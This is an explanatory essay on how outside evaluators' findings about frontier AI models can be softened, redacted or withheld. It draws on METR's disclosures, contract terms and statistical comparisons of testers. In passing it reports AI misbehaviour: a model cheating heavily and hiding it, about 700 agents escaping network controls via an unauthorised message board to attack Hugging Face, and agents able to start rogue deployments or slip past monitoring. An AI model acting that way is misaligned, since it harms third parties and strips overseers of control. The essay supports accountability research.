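# Detecting softened or withheld findings in AI evaluator reports

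## How does a test finding reach the public, and where can it be softened or lost?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. The companies that develop them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test them before release for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or planning work with pathogens. They also let some outside organisations run tests, usually called third-party evaluations. Governments, customers and journalists rely on these outside tests because a company has an obvious interest in passing its own.

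An outside evaluator often needs the developer's permission to test at all, and often works under a contract that gives the developer a say over publication. Readers therefore have reason to doubt published reports, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely lets a reader tell "whether negative findings were softened or withheld". To check this from outside, a reader has to know how a finding gets from the test to the published page. It can be changed or dropped at several points along the way, and few of these changes leave a trace.

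### Who tests, and on what terms

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, measures how much a model can do on its own. Apollo Research looks for scheming, a model's covert pursuit of aims that its developers did not intend. Governments have testers too, mainly the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commercial testers include Irregular, which OpenAI names as one of its external cybersecurity testing partners, and Faculty, a British AI company.

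Developers give outside evaluators much more than an ordinary account provides. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists early checkpoints (snapshots of a model from before its release), versions with fewer safeguards, and some of the company's own test results. Several evaluators also received the chain of thought, the raw reasoning text that a model writes before it answers, which may reveal deliberate underperformance that the answer does not. OpenAI offers all its assessors compensation, in money or in free use of its models. Some decline, and the company says that no payment depends on the result. METR accepts no payment for this work but does accept access and free tokens, the units in which developers meter use.

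Terms of access vary. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box access, where the tester can only query the model and read its outputs, from grey-box access to some of the model's internal values and white-box access to all of them. Outside evaluators often get only black-box access, and for days rather than weeks. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

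A tester's legal form matters less for candour than whether the developer can refuse to cooperate with it next time. An access-dependent evaluator needs model access, data or permission that the developer can refuse for the next model. Where testing is voluntary, this includes government institutes. An unaffiliated tester uses only public access and has no agreement with the developer about the test. One organisation can be both, in different tests. Of the fifteen model evaluation reports on its list, METR marks twelve as partnerships and three as having no company involvement. Those three all cover models from the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen families, whose weights anyone can download.

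### The route from test to system card

In a hypothetical test, an evaluator instructs an AI agent, a model that can run commands and take many steps by itself, to attack a simulated company network. After ten runs, the evaluator writes in its notes, "the agent completed the attack in 6 of 10 runs".

That sentence exists only because someone chose to test this attack and had time to do it. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among the forum's member companies, says developers bring in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". The developer judges what is likely to be meaningful. A developer may also decide not to commission any outside tests. xAI said it had commissioned none before release in its answers to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), a questionnaire from a nonprofit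 that grades AI companies on safety.

A shortage of time can also narrow a test. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with its Astra model before public release, and that it got four and reduced the scope of its assessment. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported the episode and added that under AEF-1, a voluntary standard of minimum working conditions for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. The public knows about the lost day because AEF-1 includes a list of questions about such conditions and SecureBio answered them. Most reductions in scope leave no such public record. A test that nobody ran produces no finding to withhold, so the missing evidence may be serious, but it isn't a reason to doubt the evaluator's honesty about what it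 did find.

Once the test is under way, the evaluator decides which runs count. Dropping a run because the simulated network crashed halfway through is ordinary good practice, but it is also an easy way to lose an awkward success. The evaluator may also have attacked a checkpoint that differs from the model on sale. The reporting checklist in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) therefore covers whether the evaluator tested earlier versions without reporting it, as well as the "file-drawer" risk that whole evaluations go unreported. Sometimes there is a good reason to leave a finding out. Brundage and colleagues point to safety problems that UK AISI and CAISI found before release and that developers then repaired. After a repair, the six successes describe a model that no customer will use, so a report on the released model can fairly omit them, though the public then never learns that the developer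 had missed the fault.

The record left from the test is the log of the runs. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that evaluators may ask it not to keep any of their data, and that it agrees where this is technically feasible. So the evaluator has a record of the six successes, the developer has one only in some cases, and outsiders have none.

Next, the evaluator gives the developer a private report, a fuller version delivered before or instead of publication. The contract can limit what the evaluator discloses from it. In the excerpts that OpenAI has published from its agreements, the company's confidential information includes the evaluator's work product, the terms of the agreement, and anything the evaluator produced by using a non-public model. "Non-public" also covers individual snapshots, so if the agent made its six successful attacks on a snapshot that OpenAI never released,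 the finding would stay confidential even after the finished model went on sale, unless OpenAI approved publication in writing. A separate excerpt ends the duty of confidence after two years, except for trade secrets. Outsiders usually can't see any of this, including whether a private report exists.

The developer then comments on the draft. OpenAI describes its own review as a check on confidentiality and factual accuracy. Such a check is useful because the developer may know, for example, that the agent had a tool ordinary customers lack. But an engineer may also argue that the simulated network was too easy, and the evaluator may respond by adding a hedge, a word or phrase such as "may" or "we tentatively think" that lowers the stated certainty of a claim. The evaluator may have done so because the argument was good or because they wanted access to the next model. The published sentence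 would be the same either way, so a reader would need the drafts and correspondence to know the reason. Deeper access does not remove the problem. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), on assessments in which outside staff work inside the developer, acknowledges that the two sides may disagree about which findings belong in the summary, and that the dispute may delay publication or deprive the reader of relevant context.

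Redaction is the removal of information from a report at the developer's request or under contract. The removal is visible in the report only if someone marks the place or mentions the cut, as METR does in some of its reports.

The public then sees the evaluator's own report, if it publishes one. Some evaluators post theirs in full on their websites. Prominence is most easily lost at this stage, because the evaluator can put the six successes in the opening summary or in an appendix, and evaluators told NPR that no standard governs what such reports include or omit. Readers can't tell from the published report where a finding appeared in the first draft.

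Last, the developer writes its own account in a system card, the document it publishes alongside a new model. OpenAI told a Future of Life Institute survey that it prints agreed excerpts from evaluators' reports while "having the final say" over the card's contents, and that in some cases it writes the summary itself and shows it to the evaluator first. Some other developers do not name their testers, so readers cannot look up those testers' full reports. Zhipu AI, a Chinese company, said in the same survey that it preferred not to disclose its testers' identities. The grading sheets of the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) attribute the outside tests of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro only to "third-party evaluators", but list Irregular, CAISI, UK AISI and Apollo Research by name for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

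If the evaluator is named and has published its own report, though, the system card is the one stage at which an outsider may be able to compare a finding before and after rewording. If a result appears as 6 of 10 in the evaluator's report and as "limited success" in the card, anyone can see how the developer reworded it. The comparison can reveal only the developer's changes, because anything the evaluator toned down was toned down before either document appeared.

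Evaluators can partly get around the contract because OpenAI lets them publish without its approval when they test the deployed model independently. The evaluator in the invented case could therefore repeat its ten runs after launch. By then the safeguards may block the attack, and a failure to repeat the six successes would not show that they never happened.

### What counts as softening

Softening means publishing a finding in weaker, vaguer or less prominent terms than the evaluator's evidence and judgement support. Withholding means leaving a finding out of the public report. Either can happen through redaction, when the developer asks for it or the contract requires it, or through self-censorship, when the evaluator does it unasked to protect a relationship or avoid negative consequences. METR has disclosed, NPR reported, that its work with non-public models and its free use of companies'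 products give it an incentive to keep a "cordial relationship" with those companies. This disclosure is not evidence that METR censored anything.

An evaluator can also leave things out for good reasons. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, in a post that UK AISI summarises, argues for "selective disclosure", in which evaluators are clear about a test's purpose and method but withhold hazardous chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber material and the details of tricks that defeat a model's safeguards. Evaluators may also need to protect trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can be enough to work out some details of its size and architecture. In the invented case, the evaluator could cut any such probabilities and the exact commands that got the agent into the network, and still report "6 of 10".

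This suggests a rough test of whether the conclusion survives the cut. The test is rough because confidentiality contracts also cover information that is neither hazardous nor a trade secret. For example, the OpenAI clause covers a bare success rate on an unreleased snapshot, even though that number would not help an attacker or reveal a technique.

Honest caution can be hard to distinguish from softening. For 6 successes in 10 independent runs, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval stretches from about 26 to 88 per cent, so an evaluator is right to warn against reading much into the figure. Reporting the count and the interval together conveys that uncertainty and tells the reader more than replacing the count with vague wording.

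According to the GPT-5.5 system card, as quoted by the Future of Life Institute, Apollo Research "did not find evidence that the evaluated checkpoint poses substantially elevated risk" of catastrophic harm through scheming, relative to the other models it tested. The words "evaluated checkpoint" and "substantially" narrow the claim, as does the comparison with other models. This wording may state exactly what the tests supported, and there is no sign that Apollo believed anything stronger, but readers couldn't tell from the wording alone if it had.

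### One finding in five versions

Suppose now that the evaluator's notes are accurate, that it regards the attack as important, and that one of these versions appears in public:

1. Full: "The agent completed the attack in 6 of 10 runs."
2. Redacted: "The agent completed the attack in (figure removed at the developer's request) of 10 runs."
3. Hedged: "We tentatively think that the agent may be able to complete some attacks of this kind."
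4. Averaged: "Across twelve attack scenarios, the agent succeeded in 5 per cent of runs."
5. Absent: the report does not mention the attack.

An outsider reading the redacted version knows that a number is missing and who wanted it removed, but not whether it was 0 or 10. In the hedged version, the outsider can see the hedges, but an evaluator who got a single success in ten runs could have written the same sentence in good faith.

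The averaged version is accurate. If the agent succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts at one scenario and failed all ten attempts at each of the other eleven, it succeeded in 6 of 120 runs, or 5 per cent. Readers could quickly find the 6 of 10 in a table of results for each scenario, but without the table they have no reason to look for it. The version that leaves the finding out looks the same as a report from an evaluator who never tried the attack. An outsider's best evidence of the omission would be an earlier report by the same evaluator that included the scenario, and even then the evaluator may have dropped it for lack of time.

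So an outsider could recognise from the text alone only the altered version in which the evaluator admitted the change. A search for visible gaps would tend to find the more candid evaluators and miss the rest.

A detection method has to show that the evaluator knew more, or believed something stronger, than it published. The evidence could be a log, a draft, a private report, a witness or a pattern that honest error cannot explain. Showing that the model was more dangerous than the report implied is not enough, because the evaluator may have missed the danger or run too few tests to find it.

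## What have evaluators disclosed about edits and omissions?

An evaluator's own statement is the most direct evidence outsiders have that someone edited its report. METR has made several such statements, mostly in footnotes. The earlier ones describe what OpenAI removed, or could have removed, from METR's text. From May 2026, they also cover what METR decided on its own to leave out.

### OpenAI's approval of the GPT-5 report

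METR did its first tests of frontier models, on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, under non-disclosure agreements. It later asked people not to call this work an audit. METR was neither allowed nor required to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and nobody had formally agreed that its findings would influence a release. If METR did not mention a danger in those models, readers could not conclude that it had looked for the danger and found nothing.

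In August 2025 METR published an evaluation of GPT-5, and OpenAI had to approve the text. Lucas Sato of METR listed the cuts in an online discussion of the report: details and exact wording from an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI on August 1. He said none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone.

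The checklist was a set of questions to OpenAI about the model and how the company had trained it. METR says in its *Progress Report* (2025) that the answers made it more confident that its test results were not misleading, so the cuts included part of the evidence for its conclusion. Such a cut can leave a conclusion unchanged but deprive readers of the means to judge it. To check Sato's claim about tone, an outsider would have to compare the interim report with the published one.

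METR accepted similar terms in November 2025 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, and explained them in more detail. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. METR had an "informal understanding" that the team would check for confidential information and not interfere with conclusions about safety. METR said it did not change any conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review. It acknowledged that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and for that reason told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

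METR defends this kind of review as a reasonable way to keep technical secrets from leaking, and there is no sign that OpenAI used its right to block a conclusion. But METR was relying on OpenAI's goodwill, because that right was legal and the limit on the review was only informal. METR's assurance also covers only the changes it made in response to the review. An evaluator could delete a harsh sentence before sending the draft, because it expects an objection, and still truthfully report that the review changed nothing.

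One conclusion in the same evaluation rests partly on confidential information. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. It projected that OpenAI's models would reach at most about 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026, and it treated 20 hours as a safe upper limit. The projection assumed that OpenAI might already have been using equally capable models internally for 60 days. OpenAI then gave METR confidential information relevant to that assumption, and METR judged the 20-hour limit justified. In its published table of OpenAI's assurances, METR notes on this point only that OpenAI shared confidential information. Readers can see that evidence was withheld and what METR concluded from it, but they can't check that step themselves.

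### Edits that METR has itemised

The most specific admission concerns gpt-oss, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download. METR had reviewed OpenAI's methods for testing how dangerous the model could become if someone retrained it for harmful purposes, and had recommended that OpenAI give clear criteria for its risk thresholds. METR's post originally mentioned differences between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier draft to discuss how OpenAI had responded. OpenAI asked METR to remove that passage because it considers the content of drafts confidential. METR (2025) complied, called the change a "material edit", and said that its conclusions and takeaways stayed the same.

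In this case, the public knows who asked for the cut, what METR removed and what reason OpenAI gave. METR says the passage described how OpenAI had responded to advice, so it was very different from the hazardous details that evaluators have good reason to omit. OpenAI published its own account in the model card of which recommendations it had followed and why. Readers can learn from it what OpenAI thinks it changed, but they can't check that against METR's comparison of the two versions.

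In its work with Anthropic, METR instead reviews reports that Anthropic writes on the risks of its own models. Anthropic sometimes removes passages from the public version, and in those cases METR sees a fuller text. After the first such review, METR (2025) found that Anthropic's stated reasons justified the redactions "on balance" and that the public version marked them accurately. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes the evidence for an earlier review, of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4.6 model. That evidence included a version of the report with five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public text, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

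This gives readers an assessment of the cuts from someone outside the developer who has read the removed text. It is better evidence than the developer's word alone, but the reviewing organisation may hesitate to criticise the developer because it will want the same access next year.

In May 2026, METR published two versions of its review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report (METR, 2026). METR wrote the updated version in anticipation of changes that Anthropic planned to make to its public text. It added an appendix on the differences between the two versions, and promised another review if Anthropic made further changes that materially affected METR's opinion. Readers can therefore compare the two published versions, but they can't see whether METR toned anything down in earlier drafts.

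### What METR left out of the Frontier Risk Report

These disclosures all concern things a developer wanted changed or cut. METR gave its fullest account of what it chose to hold back itself in May 2026, with a study of AI agents at work inside four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI). METR examined whether such agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public information could be published, and METR then wrote a single public report. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust against security and monitoring.

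METR did not need the companies' approval to publish its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and it rightly presented this as an improvement on earlier arrangements. As a courtesy, it sent them a draft a week before the planned publication date, and it made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. But in a footnote to the summary, METR explained why the exercise did not provide "robust accountability".

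One reason was that a company could withdraw at any point before it approved the release of its non-public information, and the public would not learn that it had taken part. Perhaps no company withdrew, but METR's list of participants would look the same if a fifth company had. A company that disliked its private report would have had the most reason to leave, so the option to withdraw could make the industry look safer than it is, even if METR was completely candid about the companies that stayed.

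Companies could also remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a removal only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it called a subjective judgement. By its own account, it cut a number of interesting details that supported its main claims without marking the cuts in the text. It could therefore still truthfully issue its redaction summary statement, the notice at the head of a report on whether undisclosed redactions mattered to its conclusions. The cuts need not have softened the claims, but they left readers with less support for them than METR had, and a sceptical reader may have believed them less as a result.

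METR wrote that its work depends on good relations with companies, and that this influenced the study's design and smaller decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its core assessment. It also tried not to invite conspicuous comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety.

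A careful editor would cut a weak and marginal claim from any report, and leaving out a claim that the evidence doesn't support is not withholding a finding. The disclosure is still informative, because METR listed its cuts of unflattering claims among the effects of needing good relations. Suppose an evaluator has twenty claims it can't fully defend, ten favourable to a company and ten unfavourable. If it drops all the unfavourable ones but keeps some of the favourable ones, the report will flatter the company, even though each cut was defensible. METR did not say in the footnote how many claims it dropped or whether it held favourable claims to the same standard, so a reader can't tell if this happened.

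METR's decision not to compare the companies was probably the greater loss to readers. A customer choosing a supplier, or a regulator deciding where to look first, would want to know which of the four companies watches its agents least carefully. Few outsiders could have answered that as well as METR, which had seen non-public evidence from all four. METR did not disclose whether it had ranked the companies privately, so readers can't tell whether it withheld a finding. The reason it gave in the footnote was its relationship with the companies. It may also have had sound methodological reasons, since companies provide different evidence and a ranking can suggest more precision than the evidence allows.

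The same report shows that an evaluator can later disclose findings it had left out. The report drew partly on a recent exercise in which METR tried to defeat Anthropic's internal safeguards, apparently the three-week test METR had announced in March. METR noted that it was discussing some of the findings for the first time, so it had held them for some weeks without publishing them. This was an omission, but METR disclosed it voluntarily, and the delay could have had an ordinary cause, such as giving Anthropic time to fix weaknesses.

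METR did not have the same freedom from approval in its next evaluation for OpenAI. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model, again under an NDA and with the approval of the communications and legal team, and printed almost the same footnote as in November. The model cheated so often in METR's tests that its estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it, and concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI could have blocked this conclusion to the extent that those scores were not public.

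METR nevertheless published some embarrassing facts about GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's detected cheating rate was the highest of any public model METR had tested with the same software, and METR wrote that the model had concealed misbehaviour. METR then called it "a reassuring sign" that OpenAI had caught and shared such behaviour, since this suggested the company would also catch worse. It also warned that a future model with fewer visible faults might worry it more, because that model could have learned to evade detection. A suspicious reader may still find METR's interpretation too kind, and the approval requirement is a reason to examine its argument closely, but the requirement doesn't show that METR believed anything harsher.

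### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests, AI agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model and acknowledges that the models involved had reduced safeguards.

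OpenAI then let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they reported that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They also described the terms of their work in more detail than evaluators usually give.

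The three spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two. OpenAI invited them back after they raised questions in a first report, and again after they noted in a second report that their data was incomplete. Each time, it gave them more to work with. Exchanges over a draft can therefore improve a report as well as weaken it, so an outsider who finds large differences between the first draft and the published text cannot assume that the developer weakened the findings.

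OpenAI set the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13, and the investigators had seven questions to answer. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, and the company's own investigation and planned remedies. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report on the incident before it was published, and their task did not include checking its claims. They could disclose these limits because OpenAI had agreed at the outset to let them describe the scope and terms.

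Readers can judge whether the seven questions were too narrow by comparing them with a METR post dated July 28, the day before the first visit. The post, listed on METR's *Updates* page, covers the questions that a thorough outside investigation of such behaviour should answer and the access it might need. A question that appears in the post but not among the seven would suggest that the scope was restricted, but not that a finding was suppressed, because the investigators may never have looked into that question.

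Within that scope, OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The investigators' private report included more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed thirty of them to be published. The investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. This is one of the few cases in which outsiders know the counts for both the private and public reports. They can tell roughly how many quotations were cut, but not how much meaning was lost. A good paraphrase keeps the content of a thought but loses its tone. For example, one agent that found the board wrote "OH MY GOD!", a reaction that a neutral summary would not fully convey.

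OpenAI also commented on matters other than confidentiality, and in response Wijk and colleagues made corrections and edits to "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone". METR had said in its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol reports that OpenAI's review led to no changes of tone, but here three investigators, two of them from METR, said that OpenAI's feedback had led to some. They did not publish the earlier wording, so readers can't tell whether the edits removed unfair insinuations or deserved criticism.

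The investigators wrote in a footnote that they knew their report might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after the next serious incident, and that this affected judgement calls they made during drafting, editing and redaction. Their concern went beyond METR's relations with one company. They added that they stood by their substantive claims and conclusions.

Even an honest and well-funded evaluator can have this motive for softening. As usual, METR accepted no payment from the developer but did accept free use of its models, which METR valued at about $400,000. METR could presumably have paid for the computing itself, since by its funding update of August 2026 it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But it could not have bought the transcripts anywhere else. An evaluator may also reasonably think that the public will be safer over ten incidents if companies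 keep inviting investigators, even if each report is a little gentler than it could be. However, a reader of any one report can't tell how much gentler it was, because the investigators did not say.

### The October 2026 pilot

METR and Redwood Research were also testing OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its agents that summer. One researcher from each organisation worked at the company between July 21 and August 11, with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied the researchers, who used company devices that never left the building. The two organisations published a summary on October 22, in which they reported finding several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since repaired the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they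 had not verified the repairs.

OpenAI received a 61-page report. As agreed, the public got a broad summary, and OpenAI could also redact sensitive information from it. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions, though they could in some earlier evaluations. They said they expected more transparency in future.

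There are good reasons to keep most of those 61 pages private. Details of how to get around a monitoring system could help an attacker or a misbehaving agent while any of the weaknesses remained. Reuters reported that companies also worry that outside staff with deep access could carry trade secrets to rivals. The evaluators said the pilot was not meant to give the public full transparency about the system, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, which relays a CNBC report.

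None of this explains why the evaluators could not independently disclose that a redaction had taken place. A sentence such as "OpenAI removed two findings from this summary" would not help anyone defeat a monitor. Wijk and his colleagues made their first two visits to OpenAI during the pilot, and they were able to work out with the company how to describe redactions in their text. METR therefore had staff or contractors at OpenAI under two sets of rules during the same weeks, and only one set allowed them to tell readers about the cuts. Outsiders can't assume that METR's disclosure practices were the same from one report to the next, even when the developer and the month are the same.

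The difference in length between 61 pages and a short post doesn't show whether important findings were withheld. A technical report may spend fifty pages on code and instructions for reproducing a fault, and a summary could leave all of that out and still keep every important conclusion. A summary just as short could also omit the most serious finding and keep the rest.

### How much weight the admissions can bear

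A commenter on METR's summary of the Frontier Risk Report argued that the footnote might be its most important part, because the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. After the Hugging Face investigation, forum commenters objected that the team was too small and the scope too narrow. One wrote that OpenAI had broad editorial control and that nobody should call the result independent, since the company could decline to invite outsiders next time. This commenter praised the investigators but criticized OpenAI, saying it had gained the good publicity of an independent investigation without submitting to one.

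OpenAI could redact non-public information and offer comments, but nothing in the published terms let it dictate a conclusion, so "editorial control" overstates the formal rights that the investigators disclosed. However, nearly all the evidence was non-public, so the right to redact covered most of what they had to report. The critics' best-supported concern is about future invitations, because METR and its co-investigators say that such considerations influenced their decisions.

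In both the Frontier Risk Report and the Hugging Face report, METR says it stands by its conclusions despite these pressures. Its published findings give some support to this. An organisation bent on pleasing developers would hardly have written that agents at leading companies could plausibly start rogue deployments, or that 700 of OpenAI's agents had joined an attack on another company. The pressures did not stop METR from publishing seriously damaging findings, but they may have affected how strongly it worded them or which smaller findings it included.

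The admissions deserve more trust than the assurances. METR had little to gain by disclosing that its need for good relations had influenced its reports, and organisations rarely invent facts that lower their own standing. Readers can therefore take it as established that pressure to soften existed in these two cases and affected some decisions. The statement that the conclusions were not affected is favourable to METR and comes from the people who made those decisions. They may well be right, but someone who has talked themselves out of a harsh sentence is badly placed to judge how the report would have read with it, and no outsider has seen that version.

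The admissions also don't show how large the effect is. A scrupulous evaluator might write the same footnote whether it dropped three trivial remarks or a major criticism. The disclosures that can be counted, such as one material edit to the gpt-oss post or thirty excerpts out of more than a hundred, cover what the developer removed or limited. METR has published no comparable count of what it left out without being asked.

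METR's admissions may not apply to other evaluators. Apollo Research, UK AISI and commercial testers such as Irregular also need developers' cooperation, which is a reason to expect similar pressure on them. But they have different funders, contracts and legal powers, so the pressure on each could be weaker or stronger than on METR. UK AISI has disclosed a gap in its testing. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the institute could not properly test whether the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards worked. This does not show whether anyone edited the findings that UK AISI did make.

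## Do dependent and unaffiliated testers reach different findings on the same model?

METR's footnotes show that the need for good relations affected some of its reports, but not how much. An outsider could try to measure the effect by comparing the published findings of METR, or any other access-dependent evaluator, with those of a tester that has no relationship to protect, on the same model. If dependent evaluators soften their findings, theirs should be milder on average.

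No systematic study seems to have compared the findings of dependent and unaffiliated testers on the same AI model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines who controls the computing, funding and model access that evaluations need. It covers twelve African projects and three joint tests by an international network of government AI institutes, but it does not compare findings. It reports that in each joint test, the institutes that led the exercise also ran the models. So even when ten institutes take part, there may be only one set of runs and nothing to compare it with.

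In the few remaining cases, several parties reported on the same model or event. Nearly always, these parties differed in other ways besides their independence.

### How large a gap means anything

Suppose an access-dependent evaluator reports that a model completed a simulated attack in 3 of 10 runs, and an unaffiliated tester reports 6 of 10 for the same attack. A suspicious reader might conclude that the evaluator left some successes out of its report.

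Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, shows how weak that inference is. Given 9 successes in 20 runs, it calculates how often two equally honest testers of the same model would split them at least as unevenly as 6 and 3 by chance alone. There are 167,960 ways to choose which 9 runs succeed, and 62,120 of them give one tester six or more, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.37.

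With 30 runs each, the same percentages (18 successes against 9) would give a p-value of about 0.04, just under the conventional threshold of 0.05. But testers who planned for 30 runs could easily miss a real difference by chance. Each tester would need about 50 runs to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference between 60 and 30 per cent, and about 400 for a difference between 60 and 50 per cent.

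Published tests of long attacks often include few attempts. UK AISI gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ten attempts at a 32-step intrusion into a simulated company network, and the model completed two, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. If the model failed all ten attempts in another tester's evaluation, the two results would still be statistically compatible (p is about 0.47). Yet one tester would truthfully report that the model had completed the whole attack, while the other would truthfully report that it never had.

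A government institute can afford more runs more easily than a university group or a volunteer can. In a harder UK AISI test from December 2026, GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, fifty runs would cost roughly $21,000.

### What else has to match

Enough runs would rule out chance as the cause of a difference in findings, but the two testers could still have tested different things. A matched comparison requires the same model version, task, number of attempts, tools, safeguards and date.

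Safeguards matter most because they differ systematically between the two kinds of tester. Unaffiliated testers get the released product, while dependent testers may also get a version with fewer protections, such as the "railfree" GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI gave METR. Charnock and colleagues warn that guardrails on a released product can hide the model's capabilities, and that usage limits may prevent testers from collecting enough runs for a statistically significant result.

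If a dependent evaluator tests a model without safeguards and an unaffiliated tester tests it with them, the difference can completely hide softening. Suppose an attack succeeds 60 per cent of the time without safeguards and 10 per cent of the time with them. To please the developer, the dependent evaluator reports its 60 per cent as "about a third", while the unaffiliated tester honestly reports 10 per cent. The softened figure is still the more alarming one, so the dependent evaluator looks more candid. A survey finding that dependent evaluators generally report more danger would therefore not show that they don't soften their findings.

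The model version raises a similar difficulty. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that OpenAI responded to UK AISI's December results by saying that the institute had tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release and that the company had launched the model with stricter safeguards. That is a fair point about the risk from ordinary customers, but the difference in safeguards also means that nobody with only public access can repeat the institute's test exactly.

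Two testers with the same version of a model can still give it different amounts of compute. UK AISI has found that raising the usual compute limits changes a model's measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. A tester with a small compute budget may therefore honestly report lower capability. Scoring can matter even more, as METR showed with its two figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, one with credit for cheating and one without.

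Press summaries can also introduce differences. TRT Haber reported that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the December test in 5 hours and 18 minutes at a cost of $50. Help Net Security gave medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for the same model and test. The lower figures presumably describe the fastest run. A reader who missed this would see a threefold discrepancy between the articles, even though the evaluator had published nothing inconsistent.

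Some discrepancies result from mistakes. On September 22, 2026, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on a set of medical questions in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) because it had misconfigured the original test. For nearly three weeks before the correction, an outside tester who ran those questions correctly could have got different results from OpenAI's without either side hiding anything.

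Models with downloadable weights avoid several of these problems. The weights stay the same after release, and testers can run them without a company's filters or limits on the number of runs. An open-weight model from a company that also invites evaluators, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, would therefore suit a matched comparison. Two testers could run the same attack on identical files, publish every run, and let readers compare how each described the results. If both succeeded in 6 of 10 runs and only the dependent evaluator called it "limited success", the difference in wording would be hard to attribute to the test.

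### METR with and without the developer

METR labels its model evaluations "Partnership" or "No company involvement", so readers can compare the two groups without differences between organisations in staff, methods and house style affecting the result. If the need for access makes METR gentler, its partnership reports should be gentler than the others.

Some of METR's reports are close enough in date to pair. METR published its report on DeepSeek-V3, produced without company involvement, on February 12, 2025, and its partnership report on OpenAI's GPT-4.5 fifteen days later. Its report on DeepSeek-R1 came out a month before the one on Anthropic's Claude 3.7. Comparing the limits METR stated, how severe it judged the risk to be, and what it recommended would not show whether it was equally frank in both groups, because all three would differ even if it were.

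Some partnership reports disclose OpenAI's right of approval, but evaluators with no agreement have no such terms to disclose. Counting all stated limits would make the partnership reports look more candid for that reason alone, so the comparison should count only limits of the tests themselves, such as too few tasks or too little time.

Severity is harder to compare, because milder wording in a partnership report can come from better evidence. METR called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a "low-risk incremental improvement". It relied on an estimated time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, and on the absence of risk-critical changes to the model's architecture or training incentives. METR would have had difficulty ruling out such changes without OpenAI. Had it tested the model alone, it would have had the same time horizon estimate but less reason for reassurance, and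 might well have written something more guarded.

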